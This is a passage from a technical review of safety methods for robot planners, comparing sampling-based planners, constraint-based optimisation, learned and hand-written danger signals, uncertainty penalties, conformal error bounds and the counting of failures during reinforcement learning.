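The cost figures are less clear. With 1,000 rollouts, the other planners' average costs were 32% to 90% higher than DualGuard's, but the spread was very wide. Borquez and colleagues counted only the runs that every planner completed, and with 60 rollouts there can't have been more than 11 of these. In those runs, the planner with the plain obstacle penalty had a 1% lower cost than DualGuard, so it did the task just as well when it avoided a collision.

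A second experiment, with a simulated quadrotor in a room with 10 spherical obstacles, provides much weaker evidence about penalties. Being inside an obstacle added 10 to the cost at each step, while each squared metre of distance to the goal added 20. At 5 m from the goal, moving 5 cm closer was therefore enough to offset about the whole penalty, so a planner could collide while correctly minimising its cost. The obstacle penalty led to 86 collisions in 100 runs, and the penalty on unavoidable collisions led to 70. Shield-MPPI collided in 21 runs and the filtered planners in none. DualGuard reached the goal in 75 runs and the best filtered penalty planner in 68, a gap about as large as its standard error.

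Borquez and colleagues also drove a miniature car around a real track, with 1,000 rollouts and 50 decisions a second. Both unfiltered penalty planners left the track at the same tight turn, though the researchers concede that fine-tuning the costs and the planner's settings might have kept them on it. Among the planners that stayed on the track, DualGuard was the fastest. A workshop version of the study reports average lap times, over three laps of a single run, of 15.06 seconds for DualGuard, 16.21 for Shield-MPPI and about 16.5 for the filtered penalty planners.

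Another group, Didier and colleagues, later reran DualGuard on the same cluttered map, but with a car that could change speed and only 100 rollouts. DualGuard reached the goal in 91% of the runs without a collision, but its cost was 55% higher than that of their own planner, ReSQ-MPPI. In simulated races, it collided in 4% of the runs. It performed poorly when the simulated car had tyre slip that the reachability calculation ignored, and they left those results out of their tables. For a robot that is still learning its dynamics, the tyre-slip result matters most, because the robot's model will always omit some of the dynamics.

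### A constraint imposed by repeated approximation

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) is the only one of the three studies that used a learned model for planning. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazards, and in the harder of two tasks it also had to avoid touching vases. Younger trained the models on recorded runs, about 0.9 million steps for the easier task and 1.15 million for the harder one, and the robot collected no further data. An episode ended at the first violation.

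The models include a learned barrier function $h$, the predicted distance to the nearest violation minus a safety margin. Each step of a plan should meet the usual barrier condition, which lets $h$ fall by at most 5%.

1. Predict the states that the current plan leads to.
2. Replace the learned dynamics, rewards and barrier condition with linear approximations around those states. The planning problem is now convex, so a standard solver can find its best solution.
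3. Solve it, with an extra cost for moving far from the current plan, because the approximations are accurate only nearby.
4. Simulate the new plan in the full learned model. Accept it if the improvement is at least a quarter of what the approximations predicted. Otherwise try again with a smaller change.
5. Repeat until the plan stops changing, or for at most 40 rounds.

Linear approximations are inaccurate where a network's output bends sharply, so Younger built the networks from smooth parts and limited how strongly they could amplify a change in their input. For a network of the size used, the approximation error is at most $52\,\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the input. This bound is 0.0052 for a change of size 0.01 and 0.52 for a change of size 0.1.

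In practice the constraint enters the convex problem as a penalty of 100 per unit of violation. This penalty is exact only for the best plan overall, but the planner finds only the best plan near its starting point. Younger therefore tried two versions. One started from the plan left over from the previous decision. The other first ran a small MPPI search, with 512 sequences in each of six rounds, and started from either the search's plan or the leftover plan, whichever was better.

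MPPI and CEM, the planners Younger used for comparison, did not add a penalty to the reward. They ranked every sequence that met the barrier condition above every one that didn't, regardless of reward. If none met it, they ranked the sequences by the size of the violation. They also simulated the averaged plan before executing it and used the best sampled sequence if the average failed the condition, which is the safeguard against unsafe averages suggested earlier. The experiment therefore compared two ways of enforcing a constraint and did not test a large penalty added to the reward.

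To equalise computing time, Younger gave these samplers 65,536 sequences per round, 128 times as many as in the small search. Over 240 matched episodes using models with one particular limit on amplification, the planner that started from a sampled plan had a violation in 21% and the samplers in 25%. The planner's rate was 3.8 percentage points lower than MPPI's, but the 95% interval ran from 9.0 points lower to 1.5 higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Over all six models with a 10-step horizon, the rates were nearly the same, with the planner's 0.1 points lower than MPPI's and 0.7 points higher than CEM's.

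The starting point had a far larger effect. Without the sampled start, the same planner with the same constraint had a violation in 58% of episodes.

The safety margin also mattered more than the choice of planner. On the easier task, widening the margin from zero to 50 cm cut the violations of the planner with the sampled start from 57% to 7%. The average return, which counts progress and goals reached, fell from 1.9 at a margin of 10 cm to 0.6 at 50 cm. On the harder task, violations fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 10 and 20 cm, but then rose to 43% at 50 cm, where the return was negative. At that margin, the ten hazards alone would cover about 15 of the region's 16 square metres if they didn't overlap, so there was often no safe route. The samplers showed the same pattern.

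The planners' returns differed more at longer horizons. The next table shows the average returns on the easier task. When the planners had equal time, the samplers used 95,040 sequences per round at a horizon of 20 steps and 120,000 at a horizon of 30.

| Horizon | Convexification from a sampled plan | MPPI, equal time | CEM, equal time | MPPI, 512 sequences | CEM, 512 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
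| 20 steps | 2.34 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 2.58 |
| 30 steps | 2.26 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.22 |

At equal computing time, convexification earned more reward than either sampler at both horizons, and the 95% intervals for the differences exclude zero. But the samplers mostly did better with 512 sequences than with the number used in this comparison, which was about 200 times as large. The equal-time comparison is fair in principle but overstates convexification's advantage, because the extra time didn't help the samplers. At 20 steps, CEM with 512 sequences had the highest average, although its lead over convexification isn't statistically significant. At 30 steps, convexification's advantage is better supported, at least over CEM, which it beat with either number of sequences. Each horizon had its own trained model and only 30 episodes, so part of the pattern may come from the models.

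If convexification settles on a plan that still violates the barrier condition, there is probably no safe plan nearby, provided that the penalty weight is large enough. A sampler's failure to find a safe sequence is less informative, because it may simply have drawn too few samples. On the harder task, convexification settled on a violating plan on 26% of steps with a 50 cm margin and on none without a margin. This signal is only local, since a safe route could still exist on the other side of an obstacle, and it is available only when the method settles within 40 rounds. With the longer horizons, the planner certified or flagged a plan this way on only about half of the steps or fewer. Younger suggests using the signal to trigger a fallback controller, but the planner in the experiments had none and kept using plans that were unsafe according to its own model.

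### Safety, performance and computing time

In the simulations by Borquez and colleagues, every planner with a reachability filter on its executed action avoided all collisions, but the filter was computed with the same equations of motion as the simulated robot. Younger used a learned model, which did not match the true dynamics exactly, and both ways of enforcing the constraint left violations in a fifth to a quarter of episodes. These occurred because a plan could meet the barrier condition in the model but violate it when executed, and because the planner sometimes found no plan that met the condition even in the model.

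Writing the constraint into the optimisation doesn't keep a robot safe if the optimiser starts from a poor plan. Didier and colleagues tested a planner that imposed the constraints through a similar series of approximations and started each decision from its previous plan. With exact dynamics, it collided in 71% of runs on the cluttered map. In tests by Gursoy and colleagues, a planner of this type didn't collide, but it hardly moved in the two most crowded solvable scenarios. Along with Younger's 58%, these results strongly support using random samples to choose the route, even when a constrained optimiser finishes the plan.

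Constraint methods also need tuning. The smoothed barrier that Coker and Cui tested led to violations when its sharpness was set too high. Younger's planner depended just as heavily on its safety margin. Choosing such a number by experiment is much like choosing a penalty weight, although a margin in centimetres is easier to interpret.

Constraints hurt task performance mainly by adding time. Filtered planners stalled, though DualGuard mostly avoided this by accounting for the filter during planning. Penalties could produce lower-cost runs when they worked. In the quadrotor test, the obstacle-penalty planner's cost was less than half of DualGuard's on the runs that every planner completed. However, there were at most 14 such runs, and the small penalty allowed a much more direct approach.

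Computing times depend on the hardware and the model, so only figures within a row of the next table are comparable.

| Constrained planner | Time per decision | Sampling planner in the same test | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualGuard, miniature car | 2.5 ms | MPPI with a penalty | 1.8 ms |
| ReSQ-MPPI, simulated racing car | 20 ms | MPPI with a penalty | 9 ms |
| Gradient-based planner, robot arm | 15–1,812 ms | MPPI with a penalty | 21–22 ms |
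| Convexification from a sampled plan, 10 steps | 400–710 ms | MPPI or CEM, 512 sequences | 30 ms |

DualGuard's timing figure excludes the reachability calculation, which must be finished before the robot starts and repeated whenever the map or model changes. BR-MPPI took 26 to 145 ms in the tests by Parwana and colleagues, depending on the robot. On the arm, the gradient-based planner was the fastest option with no obstacles in the way and by far the slowest in the ring of obstacles, whereas MPPI took about the same time in every setting.

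The robot in the field decides every 50 ms, so ReSQ-MPPI's 20 ms would be acceptable on similar hardware, but convexification would be too slow. At 0.5 m/s, the robot would cover 20 to 36 cm before each new plan was ready. With a 30-step horizon, convexification took 3.6 seconds per decision. The robot would cover 1.8 m in that time, enough to drive from the start to well inside the mud on a single decision.

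## Whether the danger signal can be trusted

Some plans in Younger's tests were safe in the learned model but not when the robot executed them. Neither a hard constraint nor a larger penalty can prevent this, because both apply to predicted states and rely on a stated danger zone.

Suppose the mud has spread since the designer mapped it, and its radius is now 60 cm instead of 50. A rollout that passes 55 cm from the centre is outside the mud on the old map, so it incurs no penalty, however large $P$ is, and satisfies any hard constraint based on the map. The robot then drives into the mud. An error in the predicted motion, such as underestimated wheel slip, has the same effect.

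The effect of ignoring model error can be large. In a simulated task in *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm that planned from camera images had to carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. Without a constraint, the arm broke the limit in every run. With a hard constraint but no allowance for model error, it still broke it in 69–75% of runs.

### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

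A model that is rarely wrong can still mislead a planner often, because the planner favors low-cost rollouts and missing a danger lowers a rollout's predicted cost. Suppose 500 of the robot's 1,000 rollouts go around the mud at a cost of 1.79, and 500 go straight through it at a cost of 1.60 plus the penalty. The model wrongly predicts firm ground for 10 of the straight rollouts, or 2%. A penalty of 100,000 or a hard constraint removes the other 490 from the average. At a temperature of 0.3, the 10 mistaken rollouts get about 4% of the remaining weight. At 0.05, they get 47%. A planner that executes only the lowest-cost rollout always picks one of the 10.

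Sampling more sequences makes this worse. If the model misses the mud in 0.1% of straight rollouts, a batch of 500 has a 39% chance of including at least one miss, and a batch of 5,000 has a 99% chance. These figures treat the errors as independent. In practice, neighbouring rollouts cross the same ground, so the model tends to be wrong about many of them or none. Exploiting model errors may be part of why extra sequences mostly didn't help Younger's samplers.

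*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) analyses failed plans as adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a network give a badly wrong answer. In three settings, the share of adversarial plans at the end of the search was 52%, 16% and 7%. With clipped actions, the shares were 37%, 16% and 1%, so extreme actions explain only some of the failures.

Planners that follow the model's gradient have the same problem. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), they often propose action sequences unlike any in the training data, and the model's errors are large on such sequences. The paper proposes running the planner's sequences in an accurate simulator and adding the actual outcomes to the training data. Without such a simulator, correcting the model this way requires a real robot to execute plans whose outcomes the model may predict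 wrongly.

### Danger zones written by hand

A designer can define the danger zone as a region on a map or as a minimum distance to the nearest obstacle. This takes no failure data, and the definition doesn't change when the model does. But the designer must be able to write the rule, and the robot must be able to measure what the rule refers to. A lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, detects a wall easily but may not distinguish flat mud from the flat field around it.

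*Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (Roth, Frey et al., 2025) compared a hand-designed rule with a learned signal on a simulated four-legged robot. The rule used the shape of the ground to predict whether the robot could cross it. Among walls and pillars, an MPPI planner reached the goal in 83% of runs with the rule and 88% with the learned signal. When the terrain included stairs and ramps, success fell to 33% with the rule and 74% with the learned signal. The rule often marked passable stairs and ramps as impassable, and would have needed retuning for each type of obstacle.

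Some dangers are even harder to define. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. A spill is easy to see in a photograph, but it is very hard to write down which positions and speeds of the arm will cause one.

### Danger learned from failures

The alternative is to train a classifier on examples of failure. The network by Roth and colleagues takes a height map of the surroundings and the robot's recent motion. For each action sequence, it predicts the robot's position over the next 5 seconds and the probability of a failure such as a collision. MPPI then penalises any rollout whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. It also counts the risk of neighbouring rollouts, which helps catch a missed collision when the error affects only one rollout.

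Roth and colleagues trained the network in simulation because real collisions would have damaged the robot. They used 15 rounds of 80,000 samples each. In later rounds, the planner proposed some of the actions, so the training data included action sequences like those it would later choose. On test terrain with obstacles, where 50–60% of samples were failures, the network missed about 13% of the failures. On flat ground, where only 0.042% of samples were failures, it missed 90% of them. Its accuracy there was 98%, but a network that always predicted safety would have scored 99.96%. Roth and colleagues attribute the failures on flat ground to glitches in the simulator.

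The risk penalty itself had a small effect. Without it, the planner's success rate fell from 88% to 86% among walls and pillars and from 74% to 69% on stairs and ramps. The effect was probably small because the network also learned that a robot stops moving when it fails. A rollout into a wall therefore ends at the wall, far from the goal, and scores badly even without a penalty.

A human guided the robot along safe paths to collect the real-world training data. Training on this data reduced position errors by about a third in forest, on snow and on pavement, but the data contained no collisions, so the failure predictions still relied on simulated crashes. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that simulated failures don't match real ones perfectly.

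Nakamura and colleagues did use real failures. They trained a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how that state changes with each action. They then trained a classifier on labelled images to identify which latent states represent failures. Finally, they used reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate a reachability calculation, which finds the states from which a failure is unavoidable. The resulting latent-space safety filter overrides any action that would lead too close to these states.

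The data for the bag of sweets covered 1,300 attempts: 1,000 in which the arm moved at random, 150 in which a person lifted the bag carefully, and 150 in which a person spilled the sweets on purpose. With a controller trained on bad grasps, the arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. Adding the filter cut this to 4, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. In a simulated task, a controller trained with a penalty for knocking over blocks knocked them over in 36% of 50 runs, compared with 20% when the filter was added.

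The filter also worked with bags of the same type in other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with some stiffer bags from another brand. Nakamura and colleagues write that it can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, which requires some unsafe training data. When they trained a simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter treated every state that required a right turn as unsafe, which only made the car too cautious. Leaving out data about failures instead makes the filter not cautious enough, because the model has no basis for predicting the danger.

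### Penalising uncertainty instead of danger

Model uncertainty is attractive as a danger signal because a robot can estimate it from ordinary driving, without a single failure. But uncertainty concerns how well the model predicts the next state, not whether that state is harmful. If the robot had driven into the mud 50 times, its networks might all correctly predict that it would sink. An uncertainty penalty would then be small for the mud, because the networks would disagree little, and large for firm ground that the robot had never crossed.

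In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested uncertainty as the only danger signal. A simulated robot had to cross a 10 m square containing eight stationary and four moving obstacles. Its lidar had a range of 5 m, but it couldn't observe the full state of its surroundings, including how the obstacles moved. The planner sampled 50 action sequences of 10 steps and executed the first action of the sequence with the lowest score. The score consisted of the distance to the goal, a small penalty for large actions, and a risk term with an adjustable weight.

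Wang compared four risk terms:

- The model's uncertainty, measured by how much its predictions varied between networks or between random variants of one network.
- The shortest lidar distance along the rollout, computed as if the obstacles stayed where the robot currently observed them.
- The time to collision, meaning the number of steps before that distance fell below 40 cm.
- A small network trained to predict whether the next step would end in a collision.

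The table shows the share of episodes with a collision. Each condition used the same 200 starting arrangements.

| Weight of risk term | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Wang's explanation is that the model was least certain in open areas with little data, while obstacles that the lidar had already detected were fairly predictable. Penalising uncertainty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. It was 0.04 in the open, 0.21 near stationary obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones.

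The increase in collision rate from 26% to 34% is the least certain part of the result. Wang gives a 95% margin of 4 to 7 percentage points for each rate and reports no test of the difference. If the two sets of episodes were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The episodes were paired, so a paired test might be more conclusive. Wang calls uncertainty "anti-correlated with safety", but its overall correlation with danger is weakly positive, and the negative correlation near moving obstacles is close to zero. The 26% baseline also doesn't match any of the four models Wang tested separately, whose collision rates ranged from 12% to 38%.

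There is much stronger evidence that uncertainty did worse than the alternatives. At a weight of 5, the difference between uncertainty and the learned predictor is highly significant. But the lidar penalty had an advantage because the simulator defined a collision by the distance to an obstacle, which is almost exactly what this penalty measured. Its result shows how well a correct hand-written danger zone can work, but does not show that sensor data are always better than a model.

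The learned predictor is harder to interpret. Wang lists its inputs as the robot's own position, velocities and action, but not the positions of the obstacles, which were randomized in every episode. It's hard to see how the network could use those inputs alone to distinguish dangerous from safe states almost perfectly, as Wang reports, so the description may be incomplete. The predictor also needed failures to learn from. Wang trained it on about 50,000 examples, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps, so the examples must come from at least 250 episodes. If a quarter of these ended in a collision, the training data included more than 60 crashes.

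Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything and the cost jumps at a boundary. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better where the robot observes the full state and the dynamics are smooth. Wang didn't test danger signals from camera images, and the lidar and time-to-collision signals have to be designed for each environment. The paper is a single-author workshop paper based on simulations, and Wang leaves the full mathematical argument to a companion paper.

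The test also provides only limited evidence about methods such as CAP, which adds uncertainty to a predicted safety cost. When Wang's planner penalised uncertainty, it had no other safety term, so its cost didn't include obstacle avoidance. The result is good evidence against replacing a danger zone with an uncertainty penalty, but the test didn't cover using uncertainty as a margin around a danger zone.

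### Error bounds from held-out data

Nath and colleagues use model error as a margin. Like SafeCARL, their method relies on conformal prediction, but it calibrates the bounds before the robot starts, on recorded transitions set aside for this purpose. For each one, it compares the predicted next state with the real one and gives the error $e$ a score

$$r = e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes the typical size and direction of the errors. For a plan of $T$ steps with a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the bound is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta/T)\rceil$ when all $n$ scores are sorted from smallest to largest. Dividing $\delta$ by $T$ allows for an error at any step of the plan.

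The planner calculates how far errors within this bound could push the robot off course, allowing for the corrections the robot would make. These possible deviations form a tube around the planned path, and the whole tube must stay out of the danger zone.

For the 56-step plans of the robot in the field and a $\delta$ of 10%, the formula requires at least 559 recorded transitions, or about 28 seconds of driving. None of these transitions has to be a failure. With exactly 559, the bound is the largest error in the sample, and with fewer it is infinite. Nath and colleagues used between 80,000 and 200,000 transitions per task, half to estimate $\Sigma$ and half to compute the bound.

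To detect the danger zone in camera images, they trained a classifier on simulated images of safe and unsafe situations, which they labelled with a known rule, such as the 9 cm height limit. This avoids failed runs, but it requires a simulator that can render failures and a designer who can define them. They calibrated the classifier's threshold on unsafe images held out from training.

The next table shows the share of runs without a violation in three simulated tasks, with about 35 runs each. For the latent-space filter, Nath and colleagues implemented their own version of the method by Nakamura and colleagues.

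| Planner | Two-joint arm | Arm carrying a cube | Two arms moving a rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Latent-space safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Constraint, no allowance for error | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| Same, but plans stay in familiar states | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Constraint with calibrated error bounds | 100% | 94% | 100% |

Restricting plans to familiar states made little difference, with two more safe runs for the cube and three fewer for the rope. Nearly all the improvement came from the calibrated tube. This fits the distinction between avoiding uncertainty and using it as a margin. A planner can stay in familiar states and still pass too close to the danger zone, and the tube lets it check whether a realistic error would take it into that zone.

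The real path is guaranteed to stay inside the tube with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the errors during planning are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, meaning that they behave like further random draws from the same source. But a planner that searches for low costs doesn't choose its actions at random, and it may favour actions with unusually large errors. Nath and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the entire tube within a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it. The tube covers only errors in the predicted motion, not the classifier's mistakes. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the permitted failure rate to 40%, so the perfect record there is much better than the guaranteed rate.

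### Where danger and lack of data coincide

Defenders of uncertainty penalties can reply that a classifier or hand-written rule covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, point out that a filter built on a world model can confidently classify a risky situation as safe if nothing in the training data resembles it. The stiffer bags of sweets may be an example.

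Seo and colleagues' filter treats high model uncertainty as a sign of possible hazards that the model hasn't learned, and uses conformal prediction to decide how much uncertainty is too much. It includes uncertainty in the reachability calculation, so it can intervene while the robot can still avoid unfamiliar situations. It also avoids the failures it has learned. Seo and colleagues report that, in simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter detected potentially unsafe situations early and reliably proposed safe, familiar actions.

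Whether uncertainty indicates danger depends largely on how the data were collected. If a careful person drives the robot around the field and avoids the mud, the model has no data there, and an uncertainty penalty keeps the robot out. The penalty also keeps the robot off any firm ground the person didn't cross, which slows it down but does no damage. In Wang's simulation, by contrast, obstacles were a normal part of every episode, so the model could learn to predict what happened near them. Uncertainty also becomes a weaker sign of danger when a robot learns from its own accidents. Each entry into the mud makes the model more certain about it, so the uncertainty penalty there shrinks and the planner needs a danger zone or classifier to keep the robot out.

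Wang proposes checking any danger signal before using it. The designer measures how well the signal distinguishes failures from safe states in held-out data, and rejects the signal if the correlation is below 0.3. Model uncertainty would have failed this check in Wang's simulation. But the check requires labelled failures, and a designer who chose uncertainty to avoid failures may not have any.

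## How many failures happen during learning

A robot that learns by trial and error usually produces its own labelled failures. If each failure breaks something, the number of failures can matter more than how well the finished controller works.

### From early proposals to Safety Gym

Researchers tried to make trial-and-error learning more cautious long before robots planned with neural networks. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) describe several early proposals in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. In 1994, Heger suggested judging actions by their lowest possible return instead of their average return. Hans and colleagues (2008) defined a fatality as any return below a threshold, and combined a function that recognises unsafe states with a backup model that leads away from them. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) counted a state as fatal if the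 robot can't get back from it to its start, such as the bottom of the slope in the earlier example. In a 2015 survey, García and Fernández divided the methods into those that change the objective, as a danger-zone penalty does, and those that use outside knowledge to make exploration safer.

In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues included safe exploration among the five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei published Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing methods. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes Safety Gym's Goal task. A robot earns a reward for reaching a circle, which then moves, and it must stay out of hazard areas and avoid touching vases. Each step with a violation adds 1 to the cost, which the environment reports separately from the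 reward. Methods are ranked by cost per episode, lowest first, and by reward only when their costs are equal.

Safety-Gymnasium replaced Safety Gym in 2023. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025), it contains all the tasks of its predecessor, which is no longer maintained. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses, violations include touching or moving a hazard, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit. The scale of the cost depends on the task, so totals from different tasks can't be compared directly.

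### Random data and first contact

Some failures happen before the planner has a model to plan with. The robot in Liu and colleagues' study took 5,000 random steps before its first training round, and CAP and ActSafe also started with data gathered without their safety measures. The danger depends on the machine. If the small robot in the field moved 2.5 cm in a random direction at every step, it would typically be only about 32 cm from its start after 165 steps, far short of the mud, but it would also learn little about driving. A quadrotor given random motor commands would probably crash within seconds.

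Other failures happen when the robot meets a hazard it hasn't learned to recognise. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared methods on eight tasks in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark based partly on Safety-Gymnasium. On two of the navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded its safety budget during training because, they explain, the robot first has to discover which behaviours are unsafe. The number of such failures depends on how well the robot generalises. If it recognises all mud after one encounter, it fails once, but if each patch looks new, it can fail at every patch.

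Liu and colleagues consider early violations inevitable for a robot with no prior knowledge. They defend this with the example of a tomato-picking robot, which damages some tomatoes while it learns but doesn't harm itself or anyone else. For more serious hazards, they suggest learning from recorded failures or in a simulator first.

### Forgetting a known danger

A robot can also repeat an earlier failure. Lipton and colleagues studied this with deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn to predict the future reward of each action and have no dynamics model. A DQN usually trains on a store of recent experience. Once it learns to avoid catastrophes, its new experience contains none, and the old examples eventually drop out of the store. A large negative reward then has no effect, because the network no longer trains on the examples that contain it. Keeping all the data only slows the forgetting,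 since catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the data.

A planner that keeps refitting its model can have the same problem. Suppose the robot spends 40 steps in the mud on its first crossing and then makes 100 clean detours of 165 steps each. The mud then makes up 0.24% of its data. If the robot keeps only the latest 10,000 steps, the mud disappears from the data after about 60 detours. This doesn't affect a danger zone drawn on a map, but a learned classifier can get worse at recognizing mud, and the model can get worse at predicting how wheels behave in it.

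Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right each turn, with random noise. The reward equals the position, so the player earns more near the top, but going past either end is a catastrophe. A good strategy is to turn back shortly before the top. The DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with more training it began to move right from every position and fell off again. When balancing a pole on a cart, it eventually had catastrophes at a constant rate.

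Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, trains a second network $F$ to predict the probability that a state leads to a catastrophe within $k$ steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last $k$ states in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. It trains $F$ on equal numbers of states from the two buffers and never deletes the dangerous ones, which takes little memory because catastrophes are rare. The DQN then trains towards

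$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda\,F(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $Q$ the predicted future reward and $\lambda$ a penalty weight (not MPPI's temperature).

In Adventure Seeker, with $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 40$, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Training more often on remembered catastrophes, without the penalty, didn't help. On the cart, $k = 5$ worked in only some runs. In the others, $F$ gave a warning only in the last five moves, when the cart could no longer recover, so Lipton and colleagues raised $k$ to 20. A learned danger zone, like a hand-drawn one, therefore needs to extend back to states where the robot can still avoid the failure.

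Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than the ordinary DQN in all three Atari games tested, and they had fewer catastrophes in Asteroids. In Seaquest, however, they lost lives about as often as the DQN. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent had a strong incentive to trade lives for reward. The penalty weight in these games was only 0.5, so the soft penalty may have permitted the trade.

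Lipton and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of time the best policy spends in danger states. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, the bound is 0.4, which is 40% of the highest possible reward. When the weight $\lambda$ is large, the bound therefore guarantees a small loss only if $\epsilon$ is tiny.

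Intrinsic fear can prevent repeated catastrophes but not the first one, because the danger buffer is empty until then.

### What a limit on the final policy leaves out

A budget of the form $\mathbb{E}[N]\le d$ applies to one policy. Learning produces a whole series of policies, and the robot executes all of them. If $N_i$ is the number of steps in the danger zone on crossing $i$, the cumulative violations after $n$ crossings are

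$$V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i.$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses the same kind of running total. The violation rate is $V_n$ divided by the total number of steps so far. The cost at convergence is the average of $N$ for the final policy alone, so limiting it does not constrain the earlier terms of the sum.

Suppose method A drives straight through the mud on its first 30 crossings, spending 40 steps there each time, and then always takes the detour. Method B takes the detour from the start but clips the edge of the mud for 2 steps on every crossing.

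| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at convergence | 0 | 2 |
| Cumulative violations, 100 crossings | 1,200 | 200 |
| Violation rate, 100 crossings | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| Separate entries, 100 crossings | 30 | 100 |
| Cumulative violations, 1,000 crossings | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Violation rate, 1,000 crossings | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Method A has the better final policy, but after 100 crossings it has spent six times as many steps in the mud as the other method. The totals are equal after 600 crossings, and after that A has the lower total. A long test can therefore hide a bad start, especially when only the rate is reported. The right measure depends on the damage. If mud wears out the motors, the number of steps in it matters. If the robot needs cleaning after each entry, the number of entries matters, and A is better even after 100 crossings. If the robot sinks, both methods fail on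 the first crossing.

The studies described earlier also measured failures differently. Thomas and colleagues counted violations that ended an episode, Ma and colleagues counted episodes that exceeded a limit, and As and colleagues allowed a warm-up in which safety didn't count, so their totals can't be used to rank the methods.

### Costs over a whole training run

Latyshev and colleagues report both the final cost per episode and the average cost per step over all of training, so readers can calculate the total. The next table covers a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot drives to goals among hazards. Training lasted 5 million steps.

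| Method | Final reward | Final cost per episode | Average cost per step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 0.0515 | 257,500 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 0.0361 | 180,500 |
| CPO, limit 25 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 0.0275 | 137,500 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 0.0160 | 80,000 |
| SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 0.0133 | 66,500 |

TD-MPC2 plans with a learned model but does not account for safety. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO are model-free methods with a limit on expected cost. SafeDreamer and SPOWL, the method by Latyshev and colleagues, combine a learned model with a safety limit.

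PPO-Lagrangian incurred 43,000 more units of cost than CPO over the whole of training, although its final policy stayed within the cost limit of 25 and CPO's did not.

SPOWL had the best final policy in the table, but it accumulated a total cost of 66,500 during training. Episodes in tasks of this kind last 1,000 steps, according to *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), so the total would have been 7,500 if every episode had incurred SPOWL's final cost of 1.5. On a harder version of the task, SafeDreamer finished with no cost, but its average of 0.0221 per step adds up to 110,500 over training.

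A robot that never exceeds the usual limit of 25 per episode can still accumulate a cost of 125,000 in 5 million steps, which makes these totals less surprising. A stricter limit can reduce the total without improving the final policy. On a box-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 33.5 under a limit of 2 and 24.2 under a limit of 25, but the stricter version incurred less than half as much cost over the whole of training. Latyshev and colleagues describe the stricter version as the worst in both reward and safety, but its cost over training was lower than the looser version's on six of their seven tasks.

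Latyshev and colleagues also tested a CEM planner that rejects action sequences above a fixed predicted cost. When the planner used long-term predictions, the cost estimates were high at first because the policy was still unsafe, and the limit prevented most exploration. When it used only the next three steps, the early estimates were too optimistic, partly because the data contained few violations. The robot learned faster with these short-term estimates but needed an extremely small limit to stay safe. SPOWL instead compares each sequence with the current policy and prefers those with at least as much predicted reward and no more predicted cost. The limit therefore tightens as the policy improves but is loose early in training, when Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur.

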